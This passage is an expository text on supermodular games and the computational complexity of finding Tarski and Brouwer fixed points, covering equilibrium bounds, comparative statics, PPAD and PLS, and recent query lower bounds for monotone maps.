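Since b̄ dominates z, we can remove everything above the players' greatest best responses to the highest profile and, similarly, everything below their least best responses to the lowest profile. Repeating this gives the same sequences as repeated best responses from the top and bottom of the lattice. These sequences converge to the greatest and least equilibria under the continuity that Milgrom and Roberts assume.

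In the joint-project game with c = 1 and efforts from 0 to 2, the best response to an effort b is ½(1 + b). The first round of eliminating dominated efforts leaves those from ½ to 1½, the second leaves those from ¾ to 1¼, and the interval keeps halving until only the equilibrium effort 1 remains. Yildiz states more generally that a supermodular game has a unique pure equilibrium if and only if this elimination leaves each player with a single strategy. The game then has no other equilibria, either mixed or correlated (where players respond to related signals). In matching pennies, by contrast, the equilibrium is unique but no strategy is dominated.

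The same bounds apply to learning. Milgrom and Roberts require only that players eventually choose strategies that are reasonable given recent play, or that lie between such strategies. For example, if a firm's two competitors recently charged 2 and 5 in one period and 3 and 4 in another, the firm may respond as if the first will charge anything from 2 to 3 and the second anything from 4 to 5. This condition covers repeated best responses, fictitious play and many forms of Bayesian learning. In a finite supermodular game, play eventually stays between the least and greatest equilibria, but it need not converge. The players in Olszewski's team game can swap efforts forever.

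Milgrom and Roberts concede that the bounds are sometimes too far apart to be useful. In the effort game with efforts 0, 1 and 2, they exclude nothing, because the extremal equilibria are (0, 0) and (2, 2), the lowest and highest profiles. The bounds can also include strategies that a mixed strategy dominates. No pure strategy dominates effort 1, but choosing 0 and 2 with equal probability does. The mixture earns −1, 0 or 1 against a partner who chooses 0, 1 or 2, while effort 1 earns ½ less in each case.

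### Who prefers which equilibrium

A game has positive spillovers if each player's payoff rises, or at least does not fall, when the others raise their strategies. If y and z are equilibria with y ≥ z, then

uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(z).

The first inequality holds because yᵢ is a best response to y₋ᵢ, and the second because of positive spillovers. Every player therefore likes the greatest equilibrium at least as much as any other, and the least equilibrium no more than any other. In the effort game, each player earns 2 at (2, 2) and nothing at (0, 0).

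The best equilibrium may still be worse for everyone than some other profile. In the joint-project game with c = 1 and efforts up to 2, each player earns 1 in the only equilibrium, but each would earn 2 if both chose effort 2.

Supermodularity does not imply positive spillovers. Milgrom and Roberts show that if some players gain when the others raise their strategies and the rest lose, the greatest equilibrium is the best one for the first group and the worst for the second. In the duopoly with a fixed cost of 20, the extremal equilibria in the reversed order are (0, 6) and (6, 0). The active firm earns 16 and the other earns nothing, so each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it is active.

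### Joins that are not equilibria

By Zhou's theorem, the equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice. *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* (2024) credits Calciano with extending this result in 2007 to games that meet the weaker, ordinal conditions. The equilibria inherit their order from the strategy profiles, but their joins and meets may differ from those computed in the lattice of all strategy profiles. The equilibria therefore need not form a sublattice, which is a subset that contains the join and meet, computed in the whole lattice, of any two of its elements.

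Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose 0, 1 or 2, and player 3 chooses 0 or 1. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2, which depend only on their own action and player 3's.

| Own action | Player 3 chooses 0 | Player 3 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |

Player 3's payoff is a₃(a₁ + a₂ − 3/2), so player 3 chooses 1 if the other two actions sum to at least 2. All payoffs have increasing differences. The pure equilibria are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1). The join of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) among all profiles is (1, 1, 0), which is not an equilibrium because player 3 would switch to 1. Players 1 and 2 would then switch to 2. The least equilibrium above both is (2, 2, 1), so this is their join among the equilibria.

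The example needs a third player who responds to the other two together. Echenique (2003), in *The equilibrium set of two-player games with complementarities is a sublattice*, proved that no such example exists with two players whose strategies are totally ordered. Suppose (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria with a < a′ and b > b′, so that their join is (a′, b). Because a and a′ are best responses to b and b′ respectively, and b > b′, the strong set order implies that a′, the larger of the two, is also a best response to b. Similarly, b is a best response to a′, so (a′, b) is an equilibrium. The same argument works for the meet.

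### Changing a parameter

Suppose that players in the effort game also receive t for each unit of effort, so that the payoff becomes

ab − 2a + a²/2 + ta.

A player still earns nothing from effort 0, and earns 2(b − 1 + t) from effort 2. Moderate effort is never best, so a player chooses effort 2 if the partner's effort is above 1 − t and effort 0 if it is below.

| Value of t | Least equilibrium | Greatest equilibrium |
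|---|---|---|
| below −1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| from −1 to 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| above 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

As t rises, the least equilibrium stays at (0, 0) until t passes 1, then jumps to (2, 2). The greatest equilibrium makes the same jump when t reaches −1, so neither equilibrium falls as t rises.

Milgrom and Roberts prove that the greatest and least equilibria never fall as the parameter t rises in a supermodular game, provided that a higher t never reduces the gain from a higher strategy. The greatest best responses B̄(x, t) then rise with t, so the set of profiles with x ≤ B̄(x, t) can only grow. The least upper bound of this set is the greatest equilibrium, which therefore cannot fall. The argument for the least equilibrium is similar. Both arguments use only order, so t does not have to be a number and could describe, for example, whether a law is in force.

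The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* also reports that if players start at any equilibrium and t rises, repeated best responses lead to an equilibrium at least as high as the old one. In the effort game, a temporary payment can therefore have a lasting effect. If t rises from 0 to just above 1, players at (0, 0) switch to (2, 2), and they stay there when t returns to 0.

The more traditional method uses the implicit-function theorem. It starts with a smooth equation for an equilibrium, such as a = θg(a) in the search model, and differentiates it:

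da/dθ = g(a)/(1 − θg′(a)).

This gives the rate at which one equilibrium moves, if the denominator is not zero. The sign of the denominator is the equilibrium's index. As θ rises from 0.9 to 1, the greatest equilibrium effort rises from 5/6 to 1 and the least stays at 0. But the middle one, which has index −1, falls from ⅔ to ½, even though matches become more valuable. It is also unstable, since a slightly higher average effort makes everyone want to search even more. According to *Strategic complementarity in games*, Echenique proved in 2002 that if a continuous path of equilibria does not rise with the parameter, the equilibria on it are unstable. This extends Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle, which linked stability to the direction in which an equilibrium moves.

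The implicit-function method follows an equilibrium only locally. When θ falls to 8/9, the two higher equilibria of the search model merge at ¾, where the denominator is zero. For lower θ, only the equilibrium at 0 remains. The order-based result also applies to this jump from ¾ to 0. In the effort game, the best response to any effort close to 0 stays at 0 while t is below 1, so the derivative of the equilibrium (0, 0) is zero and does not predict the jump.

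Unlike the order-based result, the implicit-function method gives the size of a change and does not require responses to rise. Suppose that in the duopoly without fixed costs, where the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, firm 1 receives a small subsidy of t per unit. If we reverse the order on firm 2's outputs, the order-based result implies that firm 1's output does not fall and firm 2's does not rise. Solving the equations shows that firm 1 produces 4 + 2t/3 and firm 2 produces 4 − t/3. If both firms receive the subsidy, the order-based result no longer applies, because the subsidy favours a higher strategy for firm 1 but, in the reversed order, a lower one for firm 2. We can still solve the equations, and each firm produces 4 + t/3.

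## How hard the fixed points are to find

We found the duopoly's equilibrium by solving two linear equations, but most games have no such shortcut, and a proof that an equilibrium exists need not contain a practical way to find it. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of finding one by query complexity and by running time. Query complexity treats the map f as a black box that an algorithm can only evaluate one point at a time. It is the number of evaluations needed in the worst case, ignoring any computation in between. Running time counts every step of an algorithm that receives the map as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations that computes the binary digits of f(x) from those of x.

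An algorithm is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, that is, if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Suppose the map acts on a grid with d coordinates, each of which takes N values. Writing down one point takes about d log N bits (logarithms are to base 2). If N is a million, log N is only about 20, so an algorithm that needs N steps is far from efficient.

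A lower bound on queries holds however much computing power the algorithm has. But it does not limit the running time of an algorithm that can read the function's circuit, because the circuit may contain information that evaluations at single points do not provide.

### Approximate fixed points of continuous functions

A computer cannot always write down an exact fixed point in digits, because the point may be irrational. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, give the example f(x) = ½x² + ¼ on [0,1], whose only fixed point is 1 − 1/√2. The usual task is therefore to find an ε-approximate fixed point, a point that f moves by at most ε.

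A point that the function barely moves may be far from every exact fixed point. The function x + (0.9 − x)/1000 moves 0 by only 0.0009, but its only fixed point is 0.9. Getting close to an exact fixed point is harder than finding a point that barely moves. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), no finite number of queries is enough in general.

In one dimension, finding an approximate fixed point is easy. If f(½) ≥ ½, a fixed point lies in [½, 1]; otherwise, one lies in [0, ½]. Each query halves the interval, so about 20 queries give an accuracy of one in a million, unless f is very steep.

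In a square, the value of f at one point does not tell us which half contains a fixed point. We can still cut the square in two and use Sperner's lemma to choose a half, but we must label points all along the cut, close enough together that f changes little from one to the next. If f stretches distances by at most a factor L, this takes about L/ε points.

No algorithm does much better. Hollender, Lawrence and Segal-Halevi (2023), in *Computing Approximate Roots of Monotone Functions*, report that the worst case in d dimensions takes about (L/ε)^(d − 1) evaluations. Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved the lower bound for two dimensions in 1989, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for three or more in 2005. Each further decimal digit of accuracy therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by ten in the plane, while on a line it adds three or four.

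Hirsch and his co-authors proved their bound by hiding a winding path in the domain. Points on the path move along it, points elsewhere move in a default direction, and only points near the end of the path stay almost still. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) uses an almost identical construction, in which every point that does not correspond to the end of a path moves by at least a fixed amount.

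The work required also grows exponentially with the dimension, even for a coarse approximation. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) proves this for a fixed ε and for all algorithms, including randomised ones. It also proves a similar result for games with n players who have two actions each. Finding a mixed profile in which most players are close to a best response takes exponentially many queries, in n, to a payoff table with 2ⁿ entries per player.

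Payoffs that are not concave can create the same difficulty with only two players. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it, where x and y are points in a d-dimensional cube. If f is convex in x and concave in y, algorithms can find an approximate equilibrium with a number of queries polynomial in d and log(1/ε). Without these conditions there may be no pure equilibrium, so we might settle for a point at which neither player can gain at a rate above ε by a small change. Such points are approximate fixed points of the map that moves each player a step in the direction of steepest improvement. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one can take a number of queries exponential in d, even if ε shrinks only polynomially as d grows. With only one player, about 1/ε²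 queries are enough.

### PPAD, Nash equilibria and Kakutani's theorem

The walk through rooms in the proof of Sperner's lemma has a computational counterpart called End-of-a-Line. Suppose two circuits compute at most one successor and at most one predecessor for each string of n binary digits. The strings then form separate lines and loops. We know where one line starts, so that line must also end somewhere. The problem is to find its end, or an end of any other line. Following the line from its start always works, but the line may pass through as many as 2ⁿ strings.

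PPAD is the class of search problems that we can translate into End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class translates into it in the same way. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore let us solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, but nobody has found one.

Finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function and finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a finite game are both PPAD-complete. Nash turned the problem of finding an equilibrium into one of finding a fixed point. Completeness means the reverse translation also exists, so finding approximate equilibria of finite games is as hard as finding approximate Brouwer fixed points in general.

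For two-player games, finding an exact equilibrium is also PPAD-complete. With three or more players, a game's equilibria may all involve irrational probabilities, and finding one exactly is complete for the class FIXP. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, write that this class "seems to hover beyond NP", the class of problems whose solutions we can check in polynomial time.

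Computing fixed points for Kakutani's theorem, unlike Brouwer's, requires a way to give a computer a map whose values are sets. Papadimitriou's 1994 version of the problem listed the corners of each set, which rules out sets with curved edges and sets with too many corners to list. Papadimitriou and his co-authors later described the map by a circuit that tests whether a point y is close to the set F(x) and, if it is not, gives a hyperplane that separates the two. They prove that finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-complete in this version as well, so the problem is in the same complexity class for Kakutani's theorem as for Brouwer's.

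The result also applies to games in which each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy. Finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is in PPAD. It is also PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in the class), even if the payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of bounded degree and each strategy set is a box. Strong concavity gives every player a single best response that varies continuously, so the difficulty does not come from ties between best responses.

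### Iteration and binary search

For a monotone map on the grid {1, …, N}ᵈ, iteration from the bottom finds a fixed point in at most (N − 1)d steps. If N is a million and d is 2, that is about 2 million steps.

Binary search can be much faster. In one dimension, we evaluate f at the midpoint m. If f(m) > m, monotonicity implies that f maps the set of points at or above f(m) into itself, so by Tarski's theorem that set contains a fixed point. If f(m) < m, the same is true of the set of points at or below f(m). Each query at least halves the range.

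In two dimensions, we set the second coordinate to its middle value m. The first coordinate of f(x, m) is then a monotone function of x alone, so a binary search finds an x* that this function leaves unchanged. If the second coordinate of f(x*, m) is m, then (x*, m) is a fixed point. If it is greater than m, then by monotonicity f maps the box of points at or above f(x*, m) into itself, so the search can continue there. If it is less than m, the search continues in the box of points at or below f(x*, m). Each round takes about log N queries and halves the range of the second coordinate, so the total is about (log N)² queries, or 400 if N is a million.

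Chuangyin Dang, Qi Qi and Yinyu Ye found this method, which takes about (log N)^d queries in d dimensions. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed d, but the number of queries rises quickly with d. When N is a million, the bound is 64 million queries in six dimensions, compared with 6 million steps for iteration.

Monotonicity can also speed up the search for approximate fixed points of continuous functions. If such a function on the unit cube is monotone, we can round its values to a grid with about 1/ε points per side. Rounding preserves monotonicity, and a fixed point of the rounded map is an ε-approximate fixed point of the original.

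Fixed points can be quick to find even when only part of the map is monotone. Hollender and colleagues study this by looking for roots of x − f(x). In the plane, about (log(L/ε))² evaluations are enough if one coordinate of f(x) is monotone in the other coordinate of x. In three dimensions there are six such conditions, because each coordinate of f(x) can be monotone in each of the other two coordinates of x. If all six hold, with every coordinate of f(x) rising in both of the other coordinates of x, the number of evaluations needed is still only a power of log(L/ε). If only four hold, it can grow in proportion to L/ε. Hollender and colleagues leave the case of five open.

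### The least fixed point

Binary search finds some fixed point, but not necessarily the least or greatest. The least and greatest fixed points bound all the equilibria of a supermodular game and show how those equilibria move as a parameter changes. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding the least fixed point is NP-hard even in one dimension, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

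Their proof uses satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. Given a logical formula with n variables, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Each assignment is a string of n zeros and ones, which we can read as a binary number x from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Let f(x) = x if the assignment makes the formula true and f(x) = x + 1 otherwise, and add a top point with f(2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ. The map is monotone because it moves each point up by at most one. Its least fixed point is below 2ⁿ exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

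For example, the formula "q and not p" is true only when p is false and q is true, which gives the string 01, or the number 1. The map sends 0 to 1, 1 to 1, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 4, so its least fixed point is 1. Finding some fixed point is trivial, since 4 is always one, but the formula has a solution exactly when the least fixed point is below 4. In the black-box version, an algorithm would have to check every point below the top, which takes about N queries, so iteration from the bottom is close to the best possible method.

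The same construction shows that it is hard to tell whether a fixed point is unique, because the map has a single fixed point if and only if the formula has no solution.

### Reducing Tarski's problem to Brouwer's

To compare the two theorems by running time, we need a version of Tarski's problem that always has an answer. Deciding whether a circuit computes a non-monotone map is NP-complete, so we cannot just check the circuit first. Etessami and colleagues therefore accept either a fixed point or a violation of monotonicity, a pair x ≤ y for which f(x) ≤ f(y) is false.

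Finding a Tarski fixed point belongs to PLS, the class of local search problems. In these problems, each candidate has a score and some neighbours, and the goal is to find a local optimum, a candidate with no better-scoring neighbour. We can compute scores and find a better neighbour, if there is one, in polynomial time, but the path to a local optimum may be exponentially long. Finding a pure equilibrium of a finite potential game has this form, with the potential as the score.

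For Tarski's problem, the candidates are the points with x ≤ f(x), the score is the sum of the coordinates, and the only neighbour of x is f(x). If f(x) ≤ f(f(x)), then f(x) is also a candidate, and it has a higher score than x unless x is already fixed. Otherwise x and f(x) violate monotonicity. Violations also count as candidates and score higher than any point, so the local optima are exactly the fixed points and the violations.

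To prove that the problem is also in PPAD, we extend f linearly over small simplices, as with direction-preserving maps, but here we choose simplices whose corners are in increasing order. By Brouwer's theorem, the extension has a fixed point x*. If x* is a grid point, it is a fixed point of f. If not, x* is a weighted average, with positive weights, of some corners of a simplex. Let v be the lowest of these corners and u the highest.

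If f is monotone, then f(u) ≥ u. To see this, suppose f lowered coordinate i of u, necessarily by at least 1. Every other corner y in the average is below u, so

fᵢ(y) ≤ fᵢ(u) ≤ uᵢ − 1 ≤ yᵢ.

The last inequality holds because two corners of a simplex differ by at most 1 in each coordinate. So f would lower coordinate i at u and raise it at no other corner, and the weighted average of the images could not equal x*. By the same argument, f(v) ≤ v. (If either inequality fails, two of the corners violate monotonicity, and the algorithm can return them.)

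So f maps the box above u into itself, and also the box below v. These boxes do not overlap, so the smaller one contains at most half of the points. We repeat the procedure there, and after at most d log N rounds we have a fixed point or a violation.

For example, let f send 1 and 2 to 1, and 3 and 4 to 4. The linear extension rises from 1 to 4 between 2 and 3, and crosses the diagonal at 2½. If Brouwer's theorem gives us this point, then v = 2 and u = 3, so we can continue with either {1, 2} or {3, 4}. On {1, 2}, f is constant and its fixed point is 1.

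The reduction solves a series of Brouwer problems, each depending on the answer to the one before, but PPAD's definition allows only a single translation into End-of-a-Line. Samuel Buss and Alan Johnson had stated that PPAD also contains problems solvable with a polynomial number of calls to End-of-a-Line, but left the proof to the reader. Etessami and colleagues supply it.

On finite grids, Brouwer's theorem implies Tarski's, although one is about continuity and the other about order. Economists who used Tarski's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists on a grid could have used Brouwer's instead. But the argument still relies on monotonicity in every round, first to show that f(u) ≥ u and then to keep the map inside the smaller box. A single application of Brouwer's theorem gives only a point like 2½, which is not on the grid.

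The argument also does not extend to all infinite lattices. On the interval, we could apply it to finer and finer grids, but the fixed points on those grids may converge to a point that is not fixed. For example, they can converge to ½ for the earlier map, which equals x/2 + ¼ below ½ and x/2 + ½ from ½ on. Tarski's own proof does cover that map.

A reduction in the other direction, from Brouwer's problem to Tarski's, is unlikely. Tarski's problem is in PLS, so a polynomial-time reduction would put all of PPAD inside PLS, which most complexity theorists doubt.

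### Pure equilibria of supermodular games

Etessami and colleagues prove that finding a fixed point of a monotone map is essentially the same problem as finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game. They assume that the algorithm can evaluate the players' greatest or least best responses. Finding an equilibrium reduces easily to finding a fixed point, because the map from each strategy profile to the players' greatest best responses is monotone and each of its fixed points is an equilibrium.

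For the other direction, let f be any monotone map on a grid. Two players choose grid points x and y and receive the payoffs

u₁ = −Σⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ)² and u₂ = −Σⱼ(fⱼ(x) − yⱼ)².

As in the earlier game for maps of the unit interval, the equilibria are the pairs (x, x) for which x is a fixed point of f. To check that player 2's payoff has increasing differences, let x′ ≥ x and y′ ≥ y. The gain from raising y to y′ is larger against x′ than against x by

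2Σⱼ(yⱼ′ − yⱼ)(fⱼ(x′) − fⱼ(x)),

which is not negative because f is monotone.

The game has twice as many coordinates as the map, but this does not make the equilibrium harder to find. A player's best response does not depend on that player's own strategy, so once we choose the other players' strategies, a single query gives the whole best response, however many coordinates it has. We can therefore skip the binary search for the player with the most coordinates. If two players each choose a single number, finding an equilibrium takes about log N rounds instead of (log N)².

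Suppose two firms choose quality levels from 0 to 1,000. Each firm's best response is one level above its competitor if the competitor is below 700, one level below if the competitor is above 700, and 700 if the competitor is at 700. These responses are monotone, and the only equilibrium is (700, 700). If both firms start at 0 and keep choosing best responses, they take 700 rounds to reach it. Binary search begins by setting firm 2's level to 500. Firm 1's best response is 501, and firm 2's best response to that is 502, so the equilibrium has firm 2 at 502 or above. The next midpoint is 751. Firm 1's best response is 750, and firm 2's best response to that is 749, so firm 2's equilibrium level is between 502 and 749. The search finds the equilibrium within ten rounds.

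Tarski's problem also includes several other problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. One is to compute the value of Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance move a token around a graph. Another is to solve parity games, which computer scientists use to verify that programs behave correctly.

### How many queries a monotone map requires

For some years, nested binary search seemed to be the best possible method. Etessami and colleagues proved that it is optimal in two dimensions, using maps they call herringbones. In each map, a rising path crosses the grid from the bottom corner to the top one, and the fixed point is somewhere on this path. The map moves points on the path along it towards the fixed point, and moves all other points diagonally towards the path. A query off the path shows only which side of the path the queried point is on. Finding the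 fixed point takes about log N queries on the path, and finding each new part of the path also takes about log N queries.

Dang et al. and Etessami et al. conjectured that nested binary search is also optimal in higher dimensions. Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani (2020), in *A faster algorithm for finding Tarski fixed points*, disproved this with an algorithm that needs only about (log N)² queries in three dimensions. They observed that the grid can be shrunk using any point of a two-dimensional slice that f does not move up in any coordinate, or does not move down in any coordinate, rather than a fixed point of the slice. Finding such a point takes only about log N queries. *The Mystery Deepens* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, March 2026) achieved (log N)² in four dimensions too. It then seemed possible that the exponent would stay at 2 in every dimension.

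Chen, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) proved in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* that a problem with d dimensions needs (log N)^Θ(log d) queries, up to a factor of at most 5ᵈ. The exponent of log N therefore grows in proportion to log d, whereas for nested binary search it is d. Their algorithm repeatedly reduces a problem to problems with fewer than half as many dimensions, which it can do only about log d times, and each reduction adds one factor of log N.

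Their lower bound also works by nesting, in this case of hard problems. The outer problem is a binary search for a hidden number. To determine whether a guess is too high or too low, the algorithm has to find the fixed point of a separate monotone map, where the answer is hidden. Hiding answers without breaking monotonicity is difficult because a value at one point restricts the values at all points above and below it. Chen and colleagues avoid this restriction by pairing each inner map with a mirror image of itself. If the inner map has the fixed point p on a grid with n values per coordinate, the pair has the fixed point (p, p̄), where p̄ has n + 1 − pᵢ in place of each pᵢ. When one coordinate of p rises, the matching coordinate of p̄ falls, so no two possible fixed points are comparable, and an answer at one does not restrict the answers at the others.

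One round of this construction turns a problem with d dimensions into one with 4d + 2 and multiplies the lower bound by log N. Starting from the herringbones, it gives a lower bound of (log N)³ in ten dimensions. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, independently found a construction that needs only nine. Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard*, reduced this to six, where the lower bound matches the upper bound. The six-dimensional lower bound also holds in higher dimensions, because we can add coordinates that are always 1. For algorithms that do not use randomness, these results and the upper bound of Chen and colleagues settle the problem for every number of dimensions up to ten except five.

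| Dimensions | Queries needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | log N |
| 2 to 4 | (log N)² |
| 5 | between (log N)² and (log N)³ |
| 6 to 10 | (log N)³ |

The lower bound of Chen and colleagues also applies to randomised algorithms that always return a fixed point. *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (2026) extends such bounds to quantum computers, with a lower bound of (log N)³ in eight dimensions.

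For any fixed number of dimensions d, finding a fixed point of a monotone map takes only a power of log N queries, while Brouwer's problem takes a power of 1/ε even in the plane. But if d can grow, no algorithm can solve Tarski's problem with a number of queries polynomial in d and log N, because the number required, (log N)^Θ(log d), eventually exceeds every such polynomial.

### Contraction maps

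A contraction multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction of a complete space (one without missing limit points) has exactly one fixed point, and that iteration from any starting point converges to it. The best-response map of the joint-project game is a contraction that halves distances, so 20 rounds reduce the initial error by a factor of about a million. If the factor is very close to 1, iteration can take exponentially long.

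Other methods need only polynomially many queries, even in that case. They choose each query so that the answer rules out a large share of the points that could still be the fixed point. Chen and colleagues report that this is possible for the ℓₚ norms, a family of distances that includes Euclidean distance and the largest difference in any coordinate. Uniqueness alone does not explain why contractions are easier, because the lower bound for monotone maps holds even when the fixed point is guaranteed to be unique.

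An algorithm that makes few queries can still be slow, since it may take a long time to work out which point to query next. According to *The Mystery Deepens*, polynomial-time algorithms for finding the fixed point of a contraction are known so far only for Euclidean distance.

### Running time when the map is a circuit

The lower bounds on queries do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a fixed point of a monotone map by reading the circuit that computes the map. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, November 2026) shows that no such algorithm exists if any one of several conjectures is true.

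The starting point is a version of End-of-a-Line with only one line, along which a number called the potential rises at every step. If the potential has n binary digits, the line can have up to 2ⁿ steps. The obvious way to find the end is to follow the line, and one conjecture is that no algorithm is much faster.

Batziou and colleagues translate the problem into Tarski's by placing checkpoints along the line. They use binary search to guess the string at each checkpoint, and the potential shows whether each guess is at the right place. If a guess is wrong, solving the stretch of line that leads up to that checkpoint gives the correct string at its end, which shows whether the guess was too high or too low. The method of Chen and colleagues then turns these nested searches into a monotone map. More checkpoints make the grid wider but reduce its number of dimensions. With about 2^√n checkpoints,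 the length of the map's description is exponential only in √n. A polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore find the end of the line in time exponential in √n, which is far less than 2ⁿ steps.

The AI model ChatGPT 6-Astra found a very complex first version of this reduction. Batziou and her co-authors simplified it and extended it to circuits that break the promise of a single line. They state their conjecture about the line cautiously because a similar one, the exponential time hypothesis for logical formulas, had recently turned out to be false.

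The other conjectures come from cryptography. Tarski's problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if there is no shortcut for repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large number and if certain systems of linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve. Under stronger assumptions, the running time must grow at least roughly as M^(log M), where M is the length of the circuit's description. This is faster than any polynomial in M, but much slower than 2^M.

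These results also apply to pure equilibria of supermodular games, because the two problems are equivalent. If the number of players and the number of parts in each strategy are fixed, binary search still finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. If these numbers can grow, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless all of these conjectures are false.
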